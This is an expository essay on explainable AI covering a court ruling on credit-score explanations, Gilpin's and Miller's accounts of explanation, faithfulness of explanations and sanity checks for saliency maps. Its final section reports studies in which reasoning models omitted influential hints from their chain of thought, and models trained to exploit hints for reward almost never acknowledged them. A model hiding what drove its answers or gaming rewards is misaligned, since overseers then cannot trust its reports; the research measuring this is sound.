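The Austrian credit dispute centred on a similar conflict. According to the Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company had told the customer, known as CK, that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court found in 2019 that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at her score. A later court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned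 to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the company should also give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be an adequate explanation. In Gilpin and colleagues' terms, a complete explanation can fail because it is not interpretable. A simple explanation can also fail, because the company has to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied". The information CK received suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the assessment behind the refusal apparently found the opposite. The judges said that, if so, the company would have to explain the difference. They also ruled that a company must explain a calculation even if it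 is complex.

The judges objected to complex formulas, but a simple one could still explain a decision. Most applicants could follow "the larger of your two scores must be 4", for example. The judges also did not demand completeness. They suggested telling CK how different data would have changed her result, which would cover some situations and leave out many others. Rao warns that some proposed regulations implicitly ask for explanations that are both simple and free of error, which is impossible for complex models. The court's standard avoids this problem, though it leaves national courts to decide how much a company may omit.

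A company that considers part of the information a trade secret must give that part to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The regulator may therefore receive a much fuller explanation than the customer.

### Processing, representation and explanation-producing systems

Gilpin and colleagues sort methods by what they explain about a network, and propose different evaluations for each group.

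| Focus | Question or aim | Examples | Proposed evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing | Why does this input lead to this output? | Proxy models, extracted rules, heatmaps | Completeness compared with the model, or on a substitute task |
| Representation | What information does the network contain? | Studies of the roles of layers, neurons and directions in a layer's activity | Completeness on a substitute task; ability to detect biases |
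| Explanation-producing systems | Build a network that is easier to explain | Attention, separated factors, generated sentences | Human evaluation; ability to detect biases |

Gilpin and colleagues compare explaining a network's processing to tracing a program's steps, and explaining its representation to describing a program's data structures. In the lender's network, "income was the larger score, so it set the result" explains processing, while "neuron c holds the total of the two scores" explains representation.

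Researchers can compare a proxy model's predictions directly with the original model's. DeepRED, for example, turns a deep network into a decision tree that imitates it closely, but the tree can be very large. A heatmap makes no predictions, so researchers evaluate it on a substitute task. They can use occlusion to find the parts of an image that affect the output most, and check whether the heatmap highlights them. This tests only whether the heatmap accurately shows what the network is sensitive to, which is much less than completeness as Gilpin and colleagues first define it.

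For representations, they describe a test of concept activation vectors, which are directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to human concepts. Researchers trained versions of a network on pictures with the class name written across them, and varied how often the name was correct. Some versions came to rely on the writing and others on the picture. A good method should find a strong response to the writing only in the networks that relied on it. The heatmaps in the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues failed a similar test.

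Explanation-producing systems are the hardest to evaluate. If a network's explanation of its own decision seems unreasonable, the fault may lie in the decision or in the part that generates the explanation. A reasonable-sounding explanation may hide an unreasonable decision. Gilpin and colleagues mention a system that answers questions about images and generates its explanation only after reaching an answer. People rated these explanations highly, but such ratings cannot show whether the explanations match how the system reached its answers. Human evaluation can assess completeness if people have to predict the model's behaviour, but not if they only judge how sensible an explanation sounds.

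This group also overlaps with the others. An attention network learns how much weight to give each part of its input, and a map of those weights is an explanation of processing. A network belongs to this group because someone designed it to be explained, regardless of what the explanation contains.

### Simplified descriptions and trust

Human ratings also raise an ethical problem. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations from persuasive ones and warns that judging explanations by people's preferences could build human biases into them. Herman withdrew the paper in 2019, unhappy with its writing and presentation, but Gilpin and colleagues had already taken up the argument. They reason that people prefer simpler descriptions, so researchers who rely on human ratings may end up with systems that persuade users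 without informing them.

Gilpin and colleagues call it "fundamentally unethical" to build trust in a complex system with a simplified description whose limitations users can't understand. They consider it worse if someone has optimised the description to hide undesirable features of the system. Users may then draw dangerous conclusions that are justified by the information they have. On this view, a teacher who simplifies a model and says where the simplification fails does nothing wrong.

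In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants, people who saw an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept the AI's decisions, even incorrect ones. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* also describes this study.

Gilpin and colleagues want systems to offer more detailed descriptions alongside simple ones, to avoid misleading people. They think researchers should judge a method by how it performs along the whole range from maximum interpretability to maximum completeness. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, similarly recommend measuring an explanation's fidelity to the system separately from its "persuasibility", or how well people understand and respond to it. An explanation that people like but that misdescribes the system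 would then score high on persuasibility and low on fidelity.

The lender could easily apply this remedy by adding to its income rule that a savings score of 4 also leads to approval. For a large network, the exceptions to a simple description may be as complicated as the network itself, so users could not understand the description's limitations even if someone listed them honestly. Taken strictly, the principle would then forbid using almost any simple description to increase trust.

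It also conflicts with other parts of the paper. Gilpin and colleagues include gaining users' trust among the aims of explainability. Their taxonomy covers explanations that they acknowledge do not represent how a system decides, but that offer some justification for its choices to build trust. By their own argument, these explanations are unethical unless users can understand what is missing.

### Gilpin's view in 2022

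Four years later, Gilpin stopped describing a good explanation by two measures alone. In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) call "explanation" a suitcase word, Marvin Minsky's term for a word with several meanings packed into it. They argue that researchers switch between its technical and everyday senses, and so build systems whose output counts as an explanation but does not help the people who need one.

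Gilpin and colleagues propose judging an explanation by its purpose, its audience and the information the system can provide about itself. Suppose a self-driving car hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs. The passenger needs to know that the car hit the wall to save a life, and a court needs the rules behind the decision to assign responsibility. An explanation that suits one may be useless to the others. Moshkovitz and colleagues took a similar view in 2026.

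The 2022 paper keeps interpretability as a measure and renames completeness "faithfulness". It adds elaborateness (depth of detail) and accuracy (the correctness of the explanation itself). Accuracy is hard to tell apart from faithfulness. In the paper's example, a heatmap of a cancer scan highlights the name of the hospital. Gilpin and colleagues call this explanation accurate because it is true to a faulty model, but being true to the model is what faithfulness is supposed to measure.

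They recommend high faithfulness for developers and regulators, medium for users such as doctors, and low for the people a decision affects, such as patients. Explanations for this last group should build confidence. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 ethical argument, because patients are probably the least able to see what a simplified description leaves out. Gilpin and her coauthors recognise the danger and warn against untrustworthy systems that people nevertheless trust. They cite a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues in which people accepted reasons that had only the form of an explanation.

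Their solution is a "nutrition label" that gives an explanation's purpose and its score on each measure. It might report that an explanation is 85 per cent faithful to the model. The lender's income rule would score 84 per cent if every pair of scores counted equally. But an applicant with an income score of 1 and a savings score of 4 could not tell from that number that the rule is wrong about her, and she might never apply.

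## Explanation as an answer given to a person: Miller

Miller starts from requests for explanation made by people such as an applicant asking about her own case. He surveyed more than 250 publications and argues that AI researchers have mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. In his view, the experts who build a model are badly placed to judge whether its explanations help anyone else. He concentrates on everyday explanations of why a particular thing happened and mostly leaves aside scientific explanations of general relationships.

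### Miller's definitions

Miller describes two ways to make people trust an AI system. One is to design it to base its decisions partly on how easily a person could understand them. The other is "explicitly explaining decisions to people", and he uses the word "explanation" only for this.

He then divides explanation into three things:

- **A cognitive process:** someone works out the causes of an event and selects some of them.
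- **A product:** the explanation that results from this process.
- **A social process:** an explainer passes knowledge to an explainee, usually so that the explainee can understand the causes.

For Miller, the product of explaining is "an answer to a why-question". A why-question puts "why" before a yes-or-no question whose answer is already assumed. Someone who asks "Why did the lender refuse me?", for example, assumes that the lender did refuse. The answer has to cite causes, so Miller doesn't cover explanations of what a remark meant.

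He also separates why-questions from what-questions and how-questions, and counts "what if" among the how-questions. If the applicant asks what would have happened with a savings score of 4, she is therefore asking a how-question. Yet Miller says that explanations can answer what-questions and how-questions too, so he uses the word more broadly than he defines it.

Miller treats interpretability and explainability as synonyms and defines them as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". He credits this definition to Biran and Cotton (2017), in *Explanation and justification in machine learning*, but the wording seems to be his own. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, quote Biran and Cotton as calling a system interpretable if its "operations can be understood by a human", through introspection or through an explanation that the system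 produces. *Explain To Decide* quotes the same phrase and describes Miller's version as an adaptation.

Biran and Cotton's wording concerns how a system operates, whereas Miller's concerns how well a person can understand the cause of one decision. An applicant who learns that neither of her scores was 4 understands the cause of her refusal quite well, but if the lender uses the network, she still knows nothing about how it operates.

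Miller also adopts Biran and Cotton's distinction between explanation and justification. A justification gives reasons why a decision is good, without necessarily describing how the system reached it. The lender might justify the refusal by showing that people with similar scores often miss payments. That could be a good reason to refuse her, but it would not explain how the system reached its decision, because the rule max(x1, x2) contains nothing about payments.

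Other authors connect the two more closely. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, considers only explanations meant to justify automated decisions, and points out that people need to know how a decision was reached to appeal against it. An appeal seems to need both, because the applicant has to know which rule the lender applied before she can argue that it is a bad one.

### The evidence for four findings

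Miller draws four main findings from the research: explanations are contrastive, selected and social, and causes make better explanations than probabilities do.

A contrastive explanation gives the reason one thing happened instead of another. Miller cites an experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon in which some participants described robots and others explained why the robots belonged to a particular category. Participants who gave explanations mentioned significantly fewer features than those who gave descriptions, and concentrated on the features that distinguished the categories. This supports the contrastive account for classification, but the experiment cannot show that people always have an alternative in mind, because a classification task supplies the alternatives in advance.

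People also select one or two causes out of a great many. In a study by Kahneman and Tversky, participants read about a Mr Jones, who died when a teenager under the influence of drugs drove a truck into his car. In one version, Mr Jones took an unusual route home to enjoy the view. In the other, he took his normal route but left early. Participants imagined being in his family and completed a sentence beginning "if only". Those who had read about the unusual route were more likely to change the route in their answers, and the others were more likely to change the departure time. When Kahneman and Tversky asked people to identify with the teenager's family instead, they more often changed something the teenager had done.

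The psychologist Denis Hilton later drew a causal diagram of this short story with more than 20 events and 30 causes, so the participants were clearly being selective. But they were saying what they wished had been different, which is not quite the same as telling another person why the accident happened. Miller notes that people seem to use similar criteria for both, such as whether an event was abnormal.

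The evidence about probability is less direct. Lombrozo told participants about a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several separate ones. Without information about how common the diseases were, people chose the single disease. When she supplied figures that made the combination more likely, this preference weakened, but many still chose the single disease. The preference weakened further when she stated the probability of the combination instead of leaving participants to calculate it.

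This shows that people do not simply choose the most probable explanation. Miller also claims that mentioning probabilities explains less than mentioning causes, and he supports this mainly with examples. In one, which is persuasive but not experimental evidence, a student who asks why she got 50 per cent in an exam is not satisfied to hear that most students got about 50 per cent. She wants to know what was wrong with her answers, or at least why everyone did badly.

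Miller cites an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues as evidence that explanation is social. Participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. The report described both George and the circumstances of the fight. Each participant then explained the assault to a listener, who was really one of the researchers. The participant believed that the listener already knew about George, about the circumstances, or about neither. Participants chose causes that they thought the listener did not know.

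Miller infers that an explainer needs some idea of what the explainee believes. He draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, which include saying only what is true, relevant and necessary. These rules can also apply to explanations without speech, such as diagrams.

Gilpin and colleagues would end an explanatory conversation when the person can no longer keep asking why. Miller reports a different proposal by the philosopher Douglas Walton, in which the explainer tests whether the explainee has understood or only believes she has. Walton adds a rule for stopping on practical grounds, since otherwise a person could ask for explanations forever.

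### Fact and foil

Miller illustrates contrastive explanation with an imaginary program that classifies pictures of arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. It uses five features:

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | No | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

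A person asks why the program labelled an image as a spider instead of a beetle. "Spider" is the fact and "beetle" is the foil. The program answers that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. When the person asks why it inferred eight legs and not six, it highlights the legs it counted. It then cites its training data as evidence that spiders have eight legs. The person objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the program replies that it classifies only arthropods.

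The foil rules out causes that would otherwise belong in the answer. Having six legs helps to make an animal a fly, but it doesn't explain why the program chose "fly" rather than "beetle", because beetles also have six. The only difference in the table is that flies have five eyes and beetles have two. A foil can still leave several differences to choose from. Spiders and beetles differ in four of the five features, and the question gives no reason to pick the legs over the others. The program, or its designer, must also take into account what the person knows and can easily check in the picture.

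The terms "fact" and "foil" come from the philosopher Peter Lipton, not Zachary Lipton, the computer scientist who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Miller cites both. Under Peter Lipton's Difference Condition, explaining why P happened rather than Q requires citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. He adds that the fact and foil should have largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out.

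### Two questions about the refused loan

The applicant with an income score of 3 and a savings score of 2 can ask, "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?" The answer is that neither of her scores was 4. It includes both scores because a 4 in either would have been enough for approval.

She can also ask, "Why did you refuse me and not my neighbour?" He scored 1 for income and 4 for savings. The answer now is that his savings score was 4 and hers was only 2. Their income scores also differ, but that difference is irrelevant, because she would still have been refused and he would still have been approved if they had swapped them. Swapping their savings scores would have reversed both decisions.

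Shapley values can express these answers in numbers if an approval counts as 1, a refusal counts as 0, and the foil supplies the baseline. The table shows how much of the change from approval to refusal each score accounts for:

| Compared with | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| An ideal applicant with scores of 4 and 4 | −½ | −½ |
| The neighbour with scores of 1 and 4 | 0 | −1 |
| Another neighbour with scores of 4 and 0 | −1 | 0 |

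The applicant's own scores are the same in every row, yet savings can account for all of the refusal, half of it or none, depending on the foil. The relevance scores that Montavon and colleagues' methods produced for her did not depend on a foil, and most of them gave income the larger share. They would be a poor answer to her question about the first neighbour. But the table shows that an attribution method can take account of a foil if someone knows which one the applicant has in mind.

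### Attribution and explanation

Miller holds that much of explainable AI only identifies causes, which he calls causal attribution. His argument goes roughly as follows:

- To explain something is to give someone information that answers that person's question. Hilton makes the same point about the verb "explain", which involves someone who explains, something to explain and someone to explain it to.
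- The explainer therefore has to select causes that are relevant to the question and that the person does not already know.
- Extracting a chain of causes and displaying it involves no such selection, and most lay users could not interpret the chain.
- Displaying causes is therefore attribution, and not necessarily explanation.

Experiments on irrelevant information support the need for selection. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. Participants who also received irrelevant facts about him made less extreme predictions. In a later experiment, this effect disappeared when people heard that the facts had been picked at random. Apparently the earlier participants had assumed that they were given the facts because someone thought they mattered. A lender that displayed every cause might therefore weaken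 the effect of the one that mattered.

The premise about lay users holds for some systems, such as the lender's network, but not for others, such as its one-sentence rule. Showing the applicant that rule with her scores would tell her why she was refused rather than approved, even if the lender had selected nothing. Miller's word "necessarily" allows for such cases.

An explanation also probably doesn't always need a separate explainee. By Miller's definitions, "explanation" can mean a cognitive process or its product, and a person can go through that process alone. He even allows one person to be both explainer and explainee. For example, an engineer might ask why a network labelled a photograph "horse" rather than "dog", study a heatmap that highlights a copyright tag, and answer her own question by selecting the tag as the cause.

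Miller can accept this, since he says that people may use a causal chain to obtain their own explanation. He would call the heatmap the engineer's material and her conclusion the explanation, whereas Montavon and colleagues would call the heatmap's relevance scores the explanation. The choice of word matters little to the engineer but more to the applicant, who may not have the knowledge to get from the scores to an answer. The argument therefore shows that attribution is not enough to give someone an explanation, but it does not show that a heatmap explains nothing to a person who studies it alone.

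Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, cites Miller's account as a reason not to judge heatmaps by measurements alone. Schneider tested how well seven heatmap methods, applied to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, locate things such as saints' attributes in paintings. At the most lenient overlap threshold, the best method located about 52 per cent of the items in one data set and 29 per cent in another. Schneider also surveyed people trained in art history. A heatmap that locates a lily shows where the model responded to the word "lily", but an art historian may want to know why the model identified a figure as one saint rather than another.

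### Whether all why-questions are contrastive

Miller states that an explanation is always of the form "Why P rather than Q?", even if the person leaves Q unspoken. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber disagree. They distinguish four kinds of question, which the refused applicant might put like this:

- **Plain fact:** Why did you refuse me?
- **P-contrast:** Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?
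- **O-contrast:** Why did you refuse me when you approved my neighbour?
- **T-contrast:** Why did you refuse me this year when you approved me last year?

In their view, a plain-fact question has no hidden foil. A person usually asks it out of curiosity about how something fits into the world, and the answer has to follow an unbroken chain of causes. People ask the contrastive questions when something unexpected has happened.

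Most writers on the subject would reply that the foil is only implicit. Miller gives the example "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" Someone might wonder why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window, or why Michael didn't open the door for her. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving the door closed, but a bad one if it was turning on the air conditioning. This shows that many short questions are ambiguous, but not that every short question has a specific foil.

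Reading "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not-P?" gives every question a foil, but Peter Lipton found that a full answer would then have to give all the causes of P. The contrast would no longer narrow down which causes to give, and the question would be much like Van Bouwel and Weber's plain-fact question. Miller calls such an answer "not so useful", but it might suit a regulator who wants to check the lender's whole procedure.

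The universal claim therefore seems too strong. Miller's practical advice depends only on the weaker claim that people often ask contrastive questions, and there is evidence for that. Lim and Dey, for example, found in several user studies that people commonly asked "Why not ...?" about applications that respond to their surroundings.

A program still has to find out which foil a person has in mind. Miller suggests asking, or assuming that the person expected the normal case. A system that diagnoses glaucoma could compare a patient with typical people who do not have the disease. This assumption can go wrong when there are several typical cases. If the lender compares the refused applicant with a typical successful borrower who scores 4 for income and 1 for savings, the answer will be the applicant's income. If it chooses a borrower who scores 1 for income and 4 for savings, the answer will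 be the applicant's savings.

### Simplified models as a kit for explanations

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, apply this research to proxy models. Following Miller, they hold that answers to why-questions must be contrastive, selective and interactive. They argue that most explainable AI is closer to scientific modelling than to answers of this kind. Newtonian physics, for example, is accurate enough for everyday engineering but fails at very large or very small scales. Engineers can use it safely because they know where it fails. A lay person given a simplified model of a black box usually does not know where that model fails, and may be misled.

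They illustrate one limit with an example from Miller. Someone who believes that an insect with six legs and four wings is a bee will probably still believe it on hearing that the insect has three wings, since it may have lost one. If it has two, it may be a fly. A linear model gives the number of wings a single weight, so it cannot give the second missing wing more weight than the first. Similarly, one more point on the refused applicant's savings score would change nothing, but two more would get her the loan.

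The proxy model "approve if income is 4" wrongly predicts that her neighbour was also refused, so it cannot be used to answer her question about why he was approved.

Mittelstadt and colleagues are more favourable to simplified models than Miller's argument about attribution might suggest. They call such models a "do it yourself kit" for explanations. A trained person can use a simplified model, within the range where it is accurate, to answer what-if questions and find contrastive explanations without help. Used this way, the model can be more informative than an explanation of a single decision. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend interactive methods for people affected by decisions, to make the results easier to contest.

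### Evidence instead of recommendations

Contrastive explanations of this kind concern a decision that a system has already made. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that many systems should not recommend a decision. He imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster always says what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and offers evidence for and against each option. Miller thinks AI tools should be more like Prudence, and calls this approach evaluative AI.

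When Miller described the two friends at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. This is weak evidence for the proposal, because people may not like what helps them most. Miller himself cites a 2021 study in which Buçinca and colleagues tested methods that make people think before they accept advice, such as having them decide before they see the recommendation. These methods slightly reduced over-reliance (accepting a system's advice when it is wrong), but participants liked them least.

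In the proposal, Miller also now sees contrastive explanation mainly as a way to persuade people to accept a recommendation, since it gives evidence for the recommended option and against the others. A doctor can learn from it why the system rejected a different diagnosis, but not why that diagnosis might be right. Miller instead bases evaluative AI on abductive reasoning, in which a person notices something surprising, thinks of possible causes, looks for evidence for and against each, and settles on the most plausible.

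Evaluative AI changes what the person is trying to explain. A doctor using it looks for the causes of the patient's symptoms, whereas a doctor using ordinary explainable AI looks for the causes of the system's diagnosis. *Show me the evidence* (2026) accordingly groups evaluative AI with methods that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves, and puts explanations in a separate group that helps people understand the system. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, treats evaluative AI as a new form of explainability, not a replacement for it.

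Miller recommends it for decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. It might help a loan officer with a borderline case, but not the refused applicant, who has no decision to make and wants to know why the lender refused her.

Researchers have built tools of this kind with a quantity called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e, the usual formula is

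log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

The result is positive if the evidence is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and negative if it is less probable. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) uses this measure with visual concepts to show evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses. The formula is contrastive because it compares a hypothesis with its negation, but it also relies on probabilities, which Miller had played down in his earlier findings.

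Tests of the proposal have given mixed results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments that compared it with a recommendation plus an explanation, and with an explanation alone. People who received evidence for and against the hypotheses made more accurate decisions than those who received a recommendation, and relied less on wrong advice. They were slightly more likely to reject correct advice, though less so than people who received only an explanation. They also drew more on the evidence and less on their own background knowledge, which counts slightly against Miller's hope that the method would make better use of human expertise.

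*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement in decision-making performance. The two studies' conflicting results suggest that any benefit depends on the task or on how the tool presents its evidence.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a fact-checking study of 208 people, is indirectly relevant to the proposal because participants could see the AI's predictions as well as evidence documents. They found the evidence useful significantly more often than any other information, and 64 per cent opened both documents for every claim. Even so, participants used the AI's prediction in about 36 per cent of the cases where it was wrong.

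## Whether an explanation must be true of the model

An explanation can satisfy the person who asked and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if people find it convincing. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, imagine a credit-scoring explanation that cites "employment stability" although the model does not use it. The refused applicant might well believe this, because lenders often care about steady work. But her lender's rule uses only her income and savings scores, so the explanation would be plausible but unfaithful.

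A faithful explanation can also be implausible. Miller describes the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory that people more readily accept explanations that fit what they already believe. A faithful account of how asthma affected the pneumonia model's predictions would have seemed absurd to most doctors, but a method designed only to produce plausible explanations might have hidden the model's fault.

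### What the five texts require

Montavon and colleagues use the strictest wording, because a feature that the model ignores cannot have "contributed" to its decision. Under their definition, the remark about employment stability would not count as even a poor explanation. However, the requirement depends on what "contributed" means, and their methods give different answers about whether the applicant's savings score contributed.

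Gilpin and colleagues make accuracy a matter of degree. A false account is still an explanation, but it usually has low completeness, because it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in few situations. Some false explanations could be fairly complete, though. If nearly everyone with a stable job had an income score of 4 and nearly everyone else had low scores, an explanation that cited job stability would predict most of the lender's decisions, even though the model didn't use job stability.

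Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition does not mention truth. A false but understandable account seems to satisfy it, unless the word "explain" itself implies truth. Their argument for interpretability does require explanations to be true, since nobody can judge whether a system's reasoning is sound from a description of different reasoning. One of their proposed tests, in which people choose the better of two explanations, measures only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg object to using such judgements as evidence of faithfulness, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one.

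Lipton counts some unfaithful accounts as post-hoc interpretations. His example is the program that learned to imitate human players' explanations, which may not describe the decisions faithfully "however plausible they appear". But he warns that developers who try to satisfy subjective demands may produce misleading explanations, intentionally or not. He compares this with hiring and college admissions, where attributing decisions to "leadership" or "originality" often disguises racial or gender discrimination. He therefore asks researchers to state the objective of a post-hoc method, which need not be truth, and show evidence that the method achieves it.

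Miller's position is less clear. He requires explanations to cite causes, and he calls truth necessary but not sufficient. Oxygen in the atmosphere was a known cause of the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, but a faulty seal is a better explanation because everyone takes the oxygen for granted. Yet in a footnote he extends "truth" to whatever the explainee considers likely. By that standard, the applicant's belief in the employment story would be enough for it to meet the truth requirement.

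Miller also says that if a system's explanations are meant to build trust, persuading people that a decision is correct could sometimes matter more than giving its true cause. A less likely but more convincing explanation may then be better, if it leads people to act in some positive way. He recognises that the explainer's goal in this case is trust, while the explainee wants to understand.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), which draws on Miller's review, treats this mismatch as an objection. It describes plausibility as an aim of the explainer, not a property of the explanation, and concludes that pursuing it in AI is an ethical issue. The objection is a good one. Miller may be right that people often explain to persuade, but if an applicant asks why a lender refused her and the lender chooses its answer for its effect on her, she has not received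 what she asked for.

### The argument for truth and the reply from simplification

The case for requiring truth can be put in three steps:

- People use an explanation of a model to decide whether to rely on the model, correct it or contest its output.
- Such decisions are likely to go wrong if the explanation misdescribes the model.
- People usually cannot tell from the explanation itself whether it is false.

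Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge believes the explanation describes the model's real reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case.

The first step does not cover every use of explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. This system could pass the application-grounded evaluation that Doshi-Velez and Kim consider the strongest. The argument therefore shows that an explanation must be true of the model when people want to know about the model, but not when they only want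 help with a task.

The usual reply, which Jacovi and Goldberg accept, is that every useful explanation simplifies. An interpretation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so the two will differ for some inputs. Researchers can nearly always find such an input and declare the method unfaithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg consider unproductive. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and want researchers to say when a method is faithful enough to be useful, either for a particular model and task or for a particular range of inputs.

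The reply is right about large networks, but it conflates omission with error. The lender's one-sentence rule omits every neuron but gets no decision wrong, whereas "approve if income is 4" gets some wrong. Gilpin and colleagues' ethical objection to simplified descriptions concerns limits of this kind that users cannot understand. This distinction does not justify the remark about employment stability, which does not simplify anything the model does.

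Anyone who demands a true explanation also has to specify whether it should describe the model's behaviour or its mechanism. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, many tests of faithfulness assume that two models use the same reasoning if and only if they make the same predictions. On this assumption LRP is unfaithful, because it gives the applicant different relevance scores on networks that compute the same function. But "reasoning" could instead mean the steps of the computation. The lender's sentence describes a comparison of two scores, whereas its network adds up halves of sums and differences. In that sense of "reasoning", the explanation "the lender compared your scores and took the larger" is true of the procedure in the sentence but false of the network.

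### Heatmaps of networks with random weights

A heatmap may look right without depending on anything the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by computing heatmaps for a trained image classifier, then replacing its weights with random numbers. They started at the layer nearest the output and worked down until every layer was random, measuring at each stage how closely the new heatmaps resembled the originals. They also randomised single layers while keeping the others intact. If a heatmap shows what a network has learned to rely on, it should change substantially when the learned weights are replaced.

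The methods gave different results:

- Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to draw a coarse map.
- Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through each ReLU, failed. Its heatmaps stayed the same however badly the researchers damaged the network. Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM, failed too.
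- Integrated gradients and gradient times input (the simple Taylor decomposition of Montavon and colleagues) had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the relevance scores lost their relation to the originals almost at once.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a network could only memorise them. The network learned more than 95 per cent of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still assigned positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using any network, also produced pictures much like some of the heatmaps. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, suggest that people found such heatmaps convincing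 because edges attract human attention, so a map of edges seems sensible whatever the network is doing.

Other researchers soon questioned the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the task. Both plain and guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), by Binder, Weber and colleagues including Montavon, Samek and Müller, found that the test disagreed with another measure of faithfulness, which involves blurring parts of the image and recording the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation and several kinds of LRP did badly on the randomisation test but beat the gradient methods on the blurring measure.

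Binder and colleagues give two reasons for the disagreement. First, the test gives noisy methods excellent scores, because two heatmaps of pure noise hardly resemble each other. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation.

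The lender's network shows how this can happen. If someone changes the weights in its last layer from 0.5 each to 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, an applicant with scores of 4 and 1 gets an output of 1.3, and one with scores of 1 and 4 gets 3.7. Both used to get 4. For the refused applicant, LRP (with α = 1 and β = 0) now assigns 0.7 to income and 0.4 to savings, or 64 and 36 per cent of the total, compared with 67 and 33 per cent before the change. LRP did use the new weights, but the only one that increased was on neuron b, which outputs zero for her. Nobody could tell from her heatmap how much the lender's rule had changed.

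*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review, calls sensitivity to the weights a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation. Binder and colleagues' criticism shows that "necessary" needs qualifying, since a faithful heatmap may change little when only the upper layers are random. But a heatmap that looks the same when every layer is random gives no evidence of which features contributed to the trained network's decision, even if the method does better on other images. It therefore does not meet Montavon and colleagues' definition.

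### Reasons stated by language models

Many language models now write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like an explanation of the answer, and researchers can test whether it mentions something that changed the answer. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version of the usual experiment. The researchers take questions that the model answers correctly and add a hint that suggests a wrong answer. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the wrong answer and count how often its reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

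The best-known results come from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which put six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that the reasoning is faithful. When a model had learned in training to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

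Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The share of these whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so users who see only the answer would usually miss them. The exact figures are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

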